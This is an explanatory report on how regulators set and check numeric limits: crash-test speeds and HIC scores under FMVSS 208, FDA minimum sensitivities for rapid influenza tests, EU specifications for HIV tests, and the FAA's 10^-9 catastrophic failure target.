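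The same goes for speed. A car that must pass at any speed up to 56 km/h must also pass at 40 and 25, where a badly tuned airbag might fire late or not at all. No laboratory can crash a car at every speed, so the maker has to work out at which speeds its design is weakest and be confident that it would pass at the others. The government usually tests at the top of the range, where the car has the most energy to absorb.

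In practice, the agency has to test slightly below the standard's top speed of 56 km/h. The 2005 manual requires laboratories to keep the car's speed within 0.8 km/h of the speed the agency requests, and to measure it to within 0.08 km/h. If a laboratory aims for 56 km/h and the car arrives at 56.5, the crash is more severe than the standard allows, so a failure does not show that the car breaks the law. If the laboratory aims for 55.2 km/h, the car will hit the barrier at between 54.4 and 56. At 54.4 km/h the car carries nearly 6 percent less energy than at 56, which gives the maker a small advantage.

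The maker can't count on that advantage. NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 208, Occupant Crash Protection* (2008), a later edition of the manual, states that its test conditions may be less severe than the standard's, to allow for test tolerances, and that it may omit some of the standard's requirements. It warns makers that running only the manual's tests does not guarantee compliance. The manual is neither a regulation nor an official interpretation of one. The agency can change it without notice or let a contractor depart from it, and it creates no legal rights.

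This arrangement resembles the informal leniency that the court rejected in *Paccar*. But a carmaker can bring a car to 56 km/h quite precisely, whereas truck makers could not hold a road surface at a fixed skid number, so the crash-speed rule would work without the leniency. The agency would probably also struggle to enforce a stricter condition that appeared only in the manual, by the reasoning of the 1998 Chrysler decision.

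### How much repeated crashes vary

Crash results still vary when laboratories control all these conditions. The best measurement GAO could find was a 1984 agency study in which three laboratories each crashed four Chevrolet Citations into a barrier at 35 mph. The 12 cars were built consecutively to keep differences between them small. Their HIC scores averaged 685 but ranged from 495 to 954. The limit in the official 30 mph test was 1,000. The lowest score means about a 4 percent chance of a serious head injury and the highest about 16 percent, according to the risk curve the agency later used for its consumer ratings.

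The agency traced the variation to the test procedure, the laboratories, the instruments, the dummies and the cars, but could not work out how much each contributed. In a similar study by Volvo, seven cars of the same model, the 760 GLE, scored from 697 to 1,004. The highest score was just over the old limit.

From the Citation results, GAO calculated that any score between 781 and 1,219 is statistically indistinguishable from 1,000. It also concluded that two cars' scores must differ by at least 219 points for the difference to be meaningful. That threshold should be nearer 310, because the difference between two uncertain scores varies more than the difference between one score and a fixed limit.

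GAO also had 35 mph crash results from both the agency and the maker for 119 models from 1991 to 1994. The agency's consumer programme converts head and chest readings into a rating of one to five stars. The driver's rating was the same in both tests for 55 percent of models, and the passenger's was the same for 45 percent. This is weaker evidence about the test itself, since some makers may not have followed the government's procedure exactly and may have had other results that they did not submit.

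These figures are old. The agency changed its procedures after the Citation study to make results more consistent, but by 1995 it had not repeated the experiment to check whether the changes worked. Results may well vary less for modern cars with airbags and Hybrid III dummies. The Citation figures still illustrate how a maker should respond to variation of a known size.

### Working out a compliance margin

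A maker who knows how much scores vary can use that to set a design target. If repeated scores follow a normal distribution, the band of 219 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 112. Under the old limit of 1,000, a model that averages exactly 1,000 would fail half of its tests. One that averages 781 would fail about once in 40 tests, and one that averages 655 about once in 1,000. With the Volvo's smaller variation, the last two targets rise to about 853 and 768, so the maker can design closer to the limit at the same risk.

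HIC is one of several readings, and the car fails if any of them exceeds its limit. If ten readings each had an independent one-in-40 chance of failing, the car would fail more than a fifth of its tests. In a real crash, a harder blow tends to raise several readings together, so the true figure would be lower. The maker still needs a wider margin on each reading than a calculation for that reading alone would suggest.

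The Citation figures do not apply directly to the present HIC limit of 700, because both the formula and the cars have changed. As an illustration, though, if the variation stayed at the same percentage of the average, a maker that accepted one failure in 40 would have to design for a HIC of about 530, nearly a quarter below the limit.

Makers in the early 1990s kept margins at least that large. The cars in the government's compliance tests from 1988 to 1993 averaged 487 with the Hybrid II and 390 with the Hybrid III, against a limit of 1,000. The consumer test, which produced a published star rating, was probably another reason for these margins besides fear of failing the legal test. Industry staff told GAO that they designed cars to meet the same limits in the consumer test, which was more demanding than the legal one because it ran at 35 mph instead of 30 and so involved 36 percent more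 energy.

The agency also faces this uncertainty, because it generally crashes only one car of each model. If results varied as much as the Citation's, a model that averaged 1,100, well over the old limit, would still pass a single test nearly one time in five. Averaging the results from several cars of each model would catch more bad designs, but each test destroys a new car, and Standard 208 relies instead on the maker's fear of failing.

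The regulation has sometimes eased that fear. Under the rules for the first cars required to have automatic protection, a car that failed did not count as noncompliant if the manufacturer could show that it "did not have reason to know in the exercise of due care" of the problem. This defence brought back some of the official judgement that Peck objected to, because someone had to decide how much testing amounted to due care. But it was part of the regulation, unlike the promise he called illusory. The paragraphs that set out the current crash limits do not repeat the defence.

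### From a failed test to a recall

Makers certify their own cars by labelling each one, and the agency checks a few models each year. GAO reported in 1995 that the agency favoured models that were new or redesigned, sold in large numbers, had done badly in the consumer test, or had drawn complaints. The agency listed about 50 candidates and asked the makers for their own crash-test results, which most supplied voluntarily. It used these results to shorten the list and later as a baseline for its own tests.

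It then bought cars and sent them to contract laboratories. Between 1987 and 1992 it ran 145 of these crash tests, or about 24 a year. The manual lets the maker's representatives measure the dummies' positions before the crash, so that a dispute like the one over the Chrysler anchorages can come up while there is still time to move the dummies.

A reading over the limit leads to an investigation, not an automatic penalty. The agency and the maker look for explanations, including a fault in the test. If the agency concludes that the model does not comply, the maker must stop selling it, notify owners and fix the cars free of charge. The law also allows civil penalties. By 2025 the maximums had risen to about $27,900 per vehicle and $139 million for a related series of violations, many times the 1966 amounts. A maker can avoid the penalty by showing that it took reasonable care and had no reason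 to know of the failure, but it must still recall the cars.

A maker can try to avoid the recall by petitioning the agency to declare the noncompliance inconsequential to safety. The agency publishes the petition and invites comments before it decides. Petitions succeed most easily over matters such as a misprinted label. The agency has rarely excused a car that missed a performance requirement, because it would then have to explain why the number in its own standard did not matter. The exemption lets the agency keep its written limits strict without forcing makers to recall thousands of cars over a trivial error.

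### What a good score predicts on the road

Full frontal crashes cause only some crash injuries, and GAO noted that frontal collisions of all kinds accounted for slightly more than half of the accidents that caused injuries. It then compared the results of the 35 mph consumer test with deaths among drivers who wore a belt or had an airbag, in one-car and two-car frontal crashes from 1987 to 1991. It divided the models into fifths by their predicted risk of injury. The death rate per registered vehicle was about 28 percent higher in the worst fifth than in the best, although the predicted risk was almost eight times as high. The other four groups did not differ significantly from one another.

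The test therefore identified the worst cars but did not rank the rest. That is a serious weakness in a consumer rating but a less serious one in a legal limit, which only has to separate unacceptable cars from acceptable ones. The death rates also depend on who drives each model and how, and the analysis could only roughly adjust for this.

The choice of test conditions can also do harm. In the 1990s, makers had to protect an unbelted man of average size at up to 48 km/h. They used airbags that inflated very forcefully, and some of these killed children and small adults sitting close to them. The head and chest limits measured the danger to the average man well enough, but no one was measuring the danger to a child. In 1997 the agency allowed an alternative test that less forceful airbags could pass. From 2003 it phased in the small female dummy, the lower speed for unbelted dummies and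 the tests with child dummies.

A clearer example is the "small overlap" test that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, introduced in 2012. Only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph, so the crash largely misses the main beams that absorb energy in a full frontal test. Many models did badly at first, and makers strengthened them.

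In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs that it had rated "good" on the driver's side and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned a "good" rating there, and one would have rated "poor". The makers had improved the part of the car that the test measured, and some had left the other side weaker. This was not cheating, unlike what Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. The institute began to rate the passenger's side as well in 2017, which was an easy correction because a car has only two front corners and the untested one was obvious.

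Some cars respond differently to a dummy than to a person. If a car's seat sensors switch off the airbag unless they detect a person, the airbag will not fire in a crash test. Standard 208 requires the makers of such cars to give the agency the information and equipment to override the sensors, so that the restraints work as they would with two adults in the front seats. The laboratory then has to trust that the car behaves the same way with the override as it would with people in it.

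### Dummies and automatic braking in 2026

The agency continues to develop more lifelike dummies. In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation released the design of the THOR-05F, a small female dummy with many more sensors than the Hybrid III. The agency still had to add the dummy to Part 572 and Standard 208 before using it to judge compliance. It would also have to choose limits for the new dummy, because experience with the two Hybrids suggests that a score of 700 on one dummy may not be equivalent to 700 on another.

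NHTSA also changed the rules around the crash test in 2026. In April, its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) amended the seat belt warning requirements in Standard 208. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes the amendment as easing the burden on manufacturers after they asked for more flexibility. In June, NHTSA (2026) stopped applying Standard 204, which limits how far the steering column may move backwards in a crash, to vehicles certified to Standard 208's frontal barrier requirements. The dummy in the driver's seat already measures the risk to the driver, whom the older limit was meant to protect.

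The largest new numeric standard for cars is Standard 127, on automatic emergency braking, which the agency issued in May 2024. In its track tests, a car approaches a stand-in for another vehicle or a pedestrian and must brake in time to avoid any contact. The vehicle tests run at speeds of up to 100 km/h (62 mph), and the pedestrian tests run in both daylight and darkness. The agency has to specify the stand-ins in detail, as it does crash dummies, because cameras and radar must detect them as they would a real car or person.

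Contact is easier to judge than a HIC score, but it gives the maker less information. A car that stops two centimetres short and one that stops two metres short both pass, so a maker that wants a compliance margin must measure the remaining distance. Carmakers also objected that existing technology could not reliably avoid contact at the highest speeds. This objection concerns whether the standard is practicable, the ground on which the truck brake standard was struck down in 1978.

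Within months of the original rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the test scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review both the original rule and the amended version. Carmakers nominally have until September 2029 to comply. But Harris, Cheatum and Brown reported in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the litigation, further regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration had left it unclear whether, when and in what form the standard would take effect.

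## Sensitivity requirements for diagnostic tests

A crash laboratory reads its results from instruments inside a dummy, but no instrument shows with certainty who has influenza, so a laboratory evaluates an influenza test by running a second, accepted test on the same patients and counting how often the two agree. A numeric limit for a diagnostic test therefore sets how often it must agree with the accepted test, and the choice of accepted test can determine whether it passes.

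### Sensitivity, specificity and agreement

Suppose 500 people with coughs and fevers visit a group of clinics in January. Each gives two swabs, one for a new rapid test and one for the accepted test, or comparator method. The results might look like this:

| | Comparator positive | Comparator negative |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid test positive | 80 | 16 |
| Rapid test negative | 20 | 384 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive specimens that a test reports as positive, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of truly negative specimens that it reports as negative, here 384 out of 400, or 96 percent.

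Both definitions assume that the comparator is right. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) therefore reserves the two terms for comparisons with a "reference standard", meaning the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. With any other comparator the arithmetic is the same, but FDA wants makers to call the results positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement. Two tests can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree the new one may be right. Percent agreement also depends on which test's results are used as the denominator. The rapid test agrees with 80 percent of the comparator's positives, while the comparator agrees with 83 percent of the rapid test's positives (80 out of 96).

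FDA acknowledges that opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine which method counts as the best available. Congress wanted to keep such judgement out of vehicle testing. In diagnostics, the judgement enters earlier, when people choose the method, and the counting that follows can still be objective.

The same guidance warns at length about discrepant resolution, in which a laboratory uses a third test to settle cases where the first two disagree. Suppose the third test finds that 8 of the 20 patients whom the rapid test missed never had influenza. The laboratory removes them, and sensitivity rises to 80 out of 92, or 87 percent. But the laboratory has not retested the 80 patients on whom the first two tests agreed, and some of those results may also be wrong, so it corrects only the errors that count against the new test.

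A test's measured sensitivity also depends on the specimens and the patients. Levels of influenza virus in the nose and windpipe are highest in the first day or two of symptoms, and they stay high longer in children. A test that detects 90 percent of infections in children and 70 percent in adults would score 84 percent in a study of 70 infected children and 30 infected adults, but 76 percent if those numbers were reversed.

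A positive result is more likely to be correct when the disease is more common. In the January example, 83 percent of the rapid test's positives are correct. If only 5 of the 500 patients had influenza, as might happen in summer, the same test would detect about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 20 other patients, so about one positive in six would be correct.

### Why FDA set a minimum

Rapid influenza tests detect viral proteins called antigens and give a result in 15 to 30 minutes. FDA cleared the first one for use directly on patients' specimens in 1990, and about 12 were on the market by 2014. The agency regulated them in a category it had created in 1982, when influenza tests mostly detected antibodies. No binding rule set a minimum sensitivity. A maker had to show that its test was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, so a new test could be compared with an old one that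 had low sensitivity.

When FDA proposed stricter rules for rapid influenza tests in 2014, it cited their poor performance during the 2009 pandemic. Doctors had misdiagnosed patients, with serious or even fatal consequences, according to anecdotal reports. A false negative may lead a doctor to withhold antiviral drugs from someone who needs them, and a false positive can delay treatment for the patient's actual illness.

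The agency had put the matter to an expert panel in June 2013, with two tables of evidence. The first listed the results that makers had submitted to get their tests cleared, which varied widely. Some tests had poor sensitivity even in these controlled studies. The second drew on published studies of the tests in ordinary use. FDA reported in its final order (Federal Register, 2017) that some tests performed "considerably worse" in the field than in their makers' studies.

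During the public comment period, someone objected that both tables combined different specimen types and ages. FDA replied that it had meant the tables to illustrate the problem, not to demonstrate statistical validity. The objection has some force, because the tables can't show how much of the shortfall came from the tests and how much came from late visits to the doctor or badly taken swabs. But a clinic has to test whoever comes in, so a manufacturer's figure that holds only for ideal patients is of limited use.

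The order took effect in February 2017. FDA gave makers of tests already on sale until 12 January 2018 to comply, and told them it would not notify them individually if their tests fell short. A test that missed the minimum could count as "adulterated" under federal law, and its maker had to stop selling it. The eCFR still listed the rule in July 2026.

### Two comparators, two limits

The rule's minimums depend on the comparator. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage the test must reach in the study, and the second is the minimum for the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval.

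| Comparator | Influenza A positives | Influenza B positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular test | 80, 70 | 80, 70 | 95, 90 |
| Viral culture | 90, 80 | 80, 70 | 95, 90 |

Viral culture grows the virus from a patient's specimen, so it detects only virus that can still multiply. A molecular test detects the virus's genetic material, including material from virus that can no longer multiply. It therefore finds more infections than culture does, and the additional ones often involve little virus, so an antigen test is likely to miss them.

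Suppose a molecular test finds influenza A in 100 patients, and the virus grows in culture from 85 of them. A rapid test detects 78 of those 85 and 2 of the other 15. Its sensitivity is 92 percent against culture and its agreement with the molecular test is 80 percent, and it passes by either measure. If it had detected one patient fewer in each group, it would still pass against culture, with 91 percent, but fail against the molecular test, with 78 percent.

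One commenter foresaw this and asked FDA to accept only molecular comparators. A maker could run both comparisons and submit whichever one passed, and buyers might compare two percentages without noticing that they came from different comparators. FDA admitted that results from the two methods might not be directly comparable, that laboratories performed viral culture in different ways, and that fewer now offered it. It kept culture anyway because the method had a long record of accuracy when done properly and many tests already on the market had used it.

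The rule requires a "correctly performed" culture but doesn't say how to perform one. A court would probably reject a car standard that described its test instrument that loosely, as one rejected the J963 dummy. The gap matters less for diagnostic tests, because FDA reviews each maker's study before the test goes on sale and can reject a bad culture.

The molecular comparator can also change. A maker can use any molecular test that FDA has cleared, or another method if FDA comes to accept it as at least as accurate. This lets the agency update the comparator without rewriting the rule, but a more sensitive comparator makes the limit harder to meet. If a future method found ten infections in addition to the 100 infected patients above, all too faint for the rapid test to detect, the same 80 detections would be 73 percent of 110, and the test would fail. Makers therefore have some reason to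 choose a less sensitive comparator.

The minimums also reflect what antigen tests can do. *Establishing the Performance Characteristics of In Vitro Diagnostic Devices for the Detection* (2011), FDA's earlier non-binding guidance, had recommended lower confidence bounds on antigen test sensitivity of only 60 percent for influenza A and 55 percent for influenza B. For new molecular tests, it recommended 90 percent sensitivity, with a lower bound above 80 percent. A commenter mistook the molecular recommendation for the antigen one and asked why FDA was relaxing it. FDA explained that antigen technology had always been less sensitive. The 80 percent minimum is therefore closer to a judgement about what a decent antigen test could achieve, and is not a finding that doctors can safely miss one infection in five.

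### Working the decision rule

The confidence bound makes a maker pay for a small study with a higher required score.

FDA calculates it by the score method, also called the Wilson interval. If a test detects a share p of n positive specimens, the lower bound is:

[p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a two-sided 95 percent interval, z is 1.96. The lower bound is roughly the lowest true sensitivity that could plausibly have produced the observed score. If the true sensitivity were at that bound, about 1 in 40 studies would produce a score at least that high by chance.

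For a test that detects 80 of 100 positives, the part in square brackets is 0.819 − 0.081, or 0.738. Dividing by 1.038 gives 0.711, so the lower bound is about 71 percent and the test passes. For a test that detects 40 of 50, the part in square brackets is 0.838 − 0.117, or 0.721. Dividing by 1.077 gives 0.670, so the lower bound is about 67 percent and the test fails, although it also detected 80 percent of positives.

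With 50 positives, a maker needs to detect at least 42, or 84 percent. With 30, it needs at least 26, or 87 percent. The smallest study that can pass with exactly 80 percent has 85 positives. In larger studies, a test compared with a molecular method will meet the confidence bound if it meets the 80 percent requirement.

Whether a test passes can depend on the formula used to calculate the confidence interval. For 64 detections out of 80, the score method gives a lower bound of just under 70 percent, which fails. A simpler textbook formula, which subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed share, gives 71 percent, which passes. The regulation specifies a 95 percent confidence interval but doesn't name a formula. FDA names the score method only in its published reply to a comment, where it refers makers to the 2011 guidance.

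As with cars, a maker needs a compliance margin. In a study with 100 positives, a test whose true sensitivity is exactly 80 percent will detect at least 80 of them only about 56 percent of the time. A test with a true sensitivity of 85 percent will pass about 93 percent of the time, and one with 75 percent will still pass about 15 percent of the time. In a study with only 50 positives, the 85 percent test would pass just two times in three, but a test with a true sensitivity of 90 percent would pass about 94 percent of the time. A larger study therefore helps most when a test is only somewhat better than the minimum.

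The limits apply separately to influenza A and B, and to each type of specimen the maker claims the test can handle. FDA made the specimen rule explicit after a commenter asked it to. A test for both viruses on two kinds of swab therefore has to meet the sensitivity requirement four times. If the true sensitivity is 85 percent in every case, each study has 100 positives, and the results are independent, the chance of passing all four is about 76 percent.

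### Conditions that the rule leaves to guidance

The influenza rule specifies test conditions in less detail than Standard 208, which specifies even the crash-test dummy's shoes. The influenza rule does not specify how old the patients should be, how long they should have been ill, or how the laboratory should store their swabs. Commenters asked FDA to fix the proportion of patients in each age group and to require fresh specimens, and the agency referred them to the 2011 guidance.

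In its guidance, FDA recommends enrolling patients with influenza-like symptoms in the order they arrive, testing fresh specimens and reporting results by age group. Frozen specimens are a fallback for strains that are hard to find, because freezing and thawing can alter a specimen. FDA also recommends taking the swab within three days of the first symptoms, and says this is to get the best performance from the test. Clinics see many patients as late as day five, so this recommendation could explain part of the difference between makers' results and those in the field, even if every maker followed the guidance honestly.

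To bring the study closer to real use, FDA also recommends testing reproducibility at three or more sites, with several operators at each who have the education and experience of ordinary users. The maker should train them only as much as it plans to train its customers. In FDA's example, two operators at each of three sites test each sample three times a day for five days, producing 90 results per sample. Some samples contain so little virus that the test should detect them only about 95 percent of the time, because differences between operators would not show up in samples with a lot of virus.

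A maker may lawfully depart from these recommendations but must persuade FDA that its alternative is sound. FDA also encourages makers to discuss a study's design with the agency before they run the study.

### Tests for new strains

Influenza viruses change slightly every year, and occasionally a very different strain appears. A rapid test that recognised last year's proteins may miss this year's. The FDA therefore requires manufacturers to keep testing their products after they go on sale.

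Each year the agency chooses strains in consultation with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC planned to base its selection largely on the strains that the World Health Organization picks for the annual vaccine, and to send every maker the same panel at the same time, with a standard protocol. By 31 July the maker must publish the last three years' results in the test's labelling or on a website that the labelling prominently links to.

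The timetable is shorter if the government formally identifies an influenza strain as a public health emergency or certain other kinds of threat. FDA then notifies makers when samples are available, and they have 30 days from that notice to complete the testing and 60 days from it to publish the results. The results must stay in the labelling for three years. FDA had first proposed removing them when the emergency ended, but a strain can keep circulating after that.

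Neither requirement sets a new pass mark, so for strains that appear after clearance the regulation relies on disclosure instead of a limit. If a test can't detect one of these strains, the maker can keep selling the test but must add a limitation to the labelling that names the strain. A maker breaks these rules by failing to run the tests or to publish the results.

The annual test couldn't be used to enforce the 80 percent minimum, because it uses virus grown in a laboratory instead of swabs from patients. The maker tests each strain at a series of dilutions, and a positive result at any of them counts as a detection. If a diagnostic test detected the old strain after a thousandfold dilution and the new one only undiluted, both would be recorded as detected. FDA warns doctors against reading too much into the results, since a difference in the laboratory may not be appreciable in patients.

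The 2014 draft required tests to meet the sensitivity minimums both to get clearance and "to remain on the market". The final regulation omits the quoted words, though FDA did apply the minimums to tests already on sale. Repeating the clinical study for every new strain would be slow, because a maker needs 80 or more infected patients to pass with a score near the minimum, and the strain would already be widespread by the time it found them. Testing laboratory samples gives a cruder answer much sooner. If someone in a busy clinic reads the result on the label, a doctor may be able to choose another test in time.

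### Mutation and deliberate evasion

Of the hazards covered by these three legal regimes, influenza comes closest to one that adapts, but nobody chooses its mutations in order to defeat a test. As people become immune to familiar strains, variants that their immune systems recognise less well spread further, and some of those variants also happen to escape a rapid test. The test can in principle help those variants spread, if people whose infections it misses go untreated and infect more of their contacts.

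CDC can therefore collect this season's strains, grow them and send makers a fair sample of what is circulating. It can also allow the results to be published, because a list of the strains that each test missed doesn't help the virus evade detection. A similar list of successful attacks on a language model would show people how to jailbreak it, so a regulator that held a test set for language models would have to keep much of it secret. Jailbreaks can also change faster than influenza, since a new strain takes weeks or months to spread and a person whose first jailbreak fails can try another wording in a minute.

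### HIV tests in the European Union

The European Union takes a different approach to its highest-risk diagnostic tests, which it puts in class D. These include tests for HIV, hepatitis B and C, and blood groups. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) sets "common specifications" for them, which have applied since July 2024. For the tests that first look for HIV antibodies, the main requirements are:

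| Specimens | Standard laboratory test | Rapid test |
|---|---|---|
| Known positives | At least 400 of HIV-1 and 100 of HIV-2; the test must detect all | The same |
| Unselected blood donors | At least 5,000; specificity of at least 99.5 percent | At least 1,000; specificity of at least 99 percent |
| Hospital patients | At least 200 | The same |
| Specimens likely to cause false positives | At least 100 | At least 200 from pregnant women and 100 others |

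The positive specimens must include 40 from outside HIV-1 subtype B and at least three of each available HIV-1 subtype. For a standard laboratory test, 25 of the positives must be fresh serum no more than a day old. The maker must also test at least 30 seroconversion panels, each a series of samples taken from one person at short intervals, from before the blood contains detectable antibodies until after it does.

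The US influenza rule lets the manufacturer choose the study size, but a smaller study must show higher observed sensitivity to meet the required lower confidence bound. The EU regulation sets minimum sample sizes and does not require a confidence bound. A test that detects all 400 HIV-1 specimens has a Wilson lower bound on sensitivity of about 99 percent.

Requiring a test to detect every positive specimen can fail good tests. A test with a true sensitivity of 99.9 percent would detect all 500 specimens only about 61 percent of the time. In practice the requirement is less strict, because the regulation requires the maker to resolve discrepant results as far as possible by testing the specimen with further devices, reviewing the patient's diagnosis or taking a later sample. This is close to the practice FDA warns about, though it is less of a problem if the maker has carefully established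 the status of each specimen beforehand.

The maker must also select specimens to cover different stages of infection, subtypes and mutants, rather than sampling patients at random. The result therefore shows whether the test detects known variants, but doesn't estimate how often it will miss an infection in ordinary use. For HIV, deliberate selection is probably better, because a random sample of European patients might contain very few of the rarer subtypes.

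The central requirement is poorly worded, which is surprising in a rule meant to be precise. The regulation requires that "all true positive specimens shall be identified as positive", but it defines a true positive as a known positive specimen that the device has classified correctly. Under a literal reading, every test passes. The Commission obviously meant all known positives, and a regulator would presumably read it that way.

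Other requirements in the regulation aren't numeric. Sensitivity during early infection must "represent the state of the art", and the maker must compare its test directly with a state-of-the-art device already on the European market. The standard therefore rises as tests improve, without an amendment, but a maker can't find the pass mark by reading the regulation. Most of the criteria for molecular HIV tests take this form. One exception is that the maker must test at least 100 specimens with three times the concentration of virus that the test detects 95 percent of the time, and at least 99 percent must come out positive.

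Mutation is also a problem for molecular HIV tests, and the Commission addresses it with a design requirement. A test that detects HIV's genetic material must target two independent regions of it, so that a mutation in one does not hide the virus. This requirement covers mutations that nobody has seen yet, which the annual influenza panel cannot do.

Tests for home use must meet the same standards as professional ones. The maker must also try them with at least 200 lay users who know they are positive, 400 who don't know their status and 200 at high risk of infection. In a separate exercise, at least 100 people read prepared results, a large share of which are faint. These trials address one cause of poor performance in the field, which is that customers are less skilled than laboratory staff.

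The supply of specimens is a practical constraint on all these numbers. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported that the industry group MedTech Europe had objected to the draft because some of the required samples were very hard to obtain. The European Commission kept the disputed requirements, but according to its *Common specifications*, makers can depart from the specifications only if they show that another solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well.

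An EU reference laboratory then checks whether a class D test performs as its maker claims and meets the common specifications, according to *From IVDD to IVDR*, an article from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists. These laboratories must have no financial ties to the industry. The European Commission's *EU reference laboratories* lists Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, for example, for hepatitis viruses and retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The Commission designated the first laboratories in December 2023, for four categories of test, and added two more categories in December 2025.

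The European Commission's August 2024 draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/... amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2024), would clarify some of the existing EU specifications and add new ones for seven more pathogens, including the malaria parasite and the dengue and Zika viruses. Makers would have two years to adapt. In April 2026 the Commission's list of adopted specifications still contained only the 2022 regulation.

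The EU is also revising its law on medical devices and diagnostics more broadly. The European Parliament (2025) describes the Commission's December 2025 proposal as an attempt to simplify the rules and reduce the burden on manufacturers. The BioMed Alliance, which represents European medical and research societies, welcomed the simplification but warned that parts of the proposal could weaken requirements for clinical evidence. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were still discussing the proposal in mid-2026.

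## Aviation's one-in-a-billion failure target

No test could last long enough to show that an aircraft system will fail catastrophically at most once in a billion flight hours, so aviation regulators ask the manufacturer to calculate the figure, mostly from the failure rates of individual parts. Limits for car crashes and the minimum sensitivity of influenza tests, by contrast, can be checked in a laboratory.

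The US requirement is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers most systems on transport category airplanes, the class that includes airliners. The current text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September.

### Words in the regulation, numbers in a circular

Section 25.1309 regulates "failure conditions". A failure condition is a state, such as the loss of every airspeed display, that results from one or more failures and affects the aircraft or the people in or near it. The worse the effect, the less likely the failure condition must be. A catastrophic one must be "extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure".

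The regulation defines these probability terms without figures. A failure condition is extremely improbable if it is not expected to occur during the whole operating life of all airplanes of the type. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the figures as part of one acceptable way to comply. In the table, 10^-5 means one in 100,000, 10^-7 one in ten million and 10^-9 one in a billion.

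| Failure condition | Typical effect | Term in the regulation | Figure in the circular, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | On the order of 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10^-9 or less |

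The circular has no force of law, and a manufacturer can propose another method. The FAA treats meeting the figure as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that the design complies. If experience suggests that a failure condition can happen, the agency will not rule it out because of a calculated probability of 10^-9.

Car and influenza rules put the pass mark in the regulation and some of the method in guidance. Under section 25.1309, by contrast, the binding requirement is a phrase, and FAA engineers decide whether the evidence satisfies it. Peck would probably not have accepted that in a vehicle standard, but an aircraft manufacturer learns the FAA's opinion before it sells anything.

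The choice of category can matter as much as the calculation, because each step between categories changes the target by a factor of 100. Canada's regulator wanted FAA to treat any failure that could kill someone as catastrophic. FAA declined, partly to stay consistent with European practice, so a failure that might kill one passenger can count as hazardous. The circular defines "multiple" deaths as two or more, but nothing defines the "relatively small number" that a hazardous failure may kill. FAA proposed defining it as one, but dropped the idea after Airbus, Boeing and others called it too restrictive. Manufacturers have drawn the line differently depending on aircraft and fleet size, and FAA still accepts this.

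### How regulators arrived at 10^-9

For years FAA mainly checked that no single fault would bring an aircraft down. That check became inadequate as systems grew more complex and more of them became critical, so in 1970 the agency revised its rules to cover combinations of faults. The revised rules used words such as "improbable", which engineers needed defined. FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) gave two figures, 10^-5 for improbable and 10^-9 for extremely improbable. It called them "goals" and treated the ranges as overlapping, because estimates of such small probabilities are inexact. The intermediate figure of 10^-7 belongs to the hazardous category, which European regulators kept from the older British rules and FAA formally added in 2024.

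The figure of 10^-9 came from British regulators, who worked it out in and after the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. Their argument had three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10^-6.
2. Roughly a tenth of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems, so all catastrophic system failures together should stay below 10^-7.
3. Checking that total for a whole aircraft was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 10^-9.

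The first step is based on accident records, the second on a rough estimate and the third on a convenient assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, the same argument would give each a limit of 10^-10. The number of conditions depends on how finely engineers divide the failures. A manufacturer that split one condition into ten would have ten allowances instead of one, which is one reason the FAA wants early agreement on the list.

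A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million flight hours. A failure condition with a probability of exactly 10^-9 per hour has about a 6 percent chance of occurring in that fleet, which fits the phrase "not anticipated to occur" fairly well. If there were 100 such conditions, each at the limit, the fleet would suffer about six catastrophic failures. Real designs presumably do better on most of them. The FAA says the figures are not accident-rate goals, and it defends them mainly on the grounds that aircraft designed with them and the accompanying engineering rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

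### What the calculation holds fixed

The target is expressed as an average probability per flight hour, which is the number of times a failure condition is predicted to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. In practice, engineers calculate the probability for a flight of average length and divide by that length in hours. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* explains the division as a way to apply one threshold to short-range and long-range aircraft. Airliners cruise at similar speeds, so risk per hour is roughly proportional to risk per mile.

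A typical calculation goes like this:

1. Engineers list what each system does and ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly. They then sort the resulting failure conditions by severity.
2. For each catastrophic condition, they draw a fault tree, a diagram of all the combinations of failures that could cause it.
3. They assign each part a failure rate, preferably from service records of similar parts in similar conditions. The rate should describe a part that is past its early defects and not yet worn out.
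4. They calculate the probability of each combination on an average flight and add the results.
5. If a part can stay broken unnoticed for several flights, they average the probability over all the flights between inspections.

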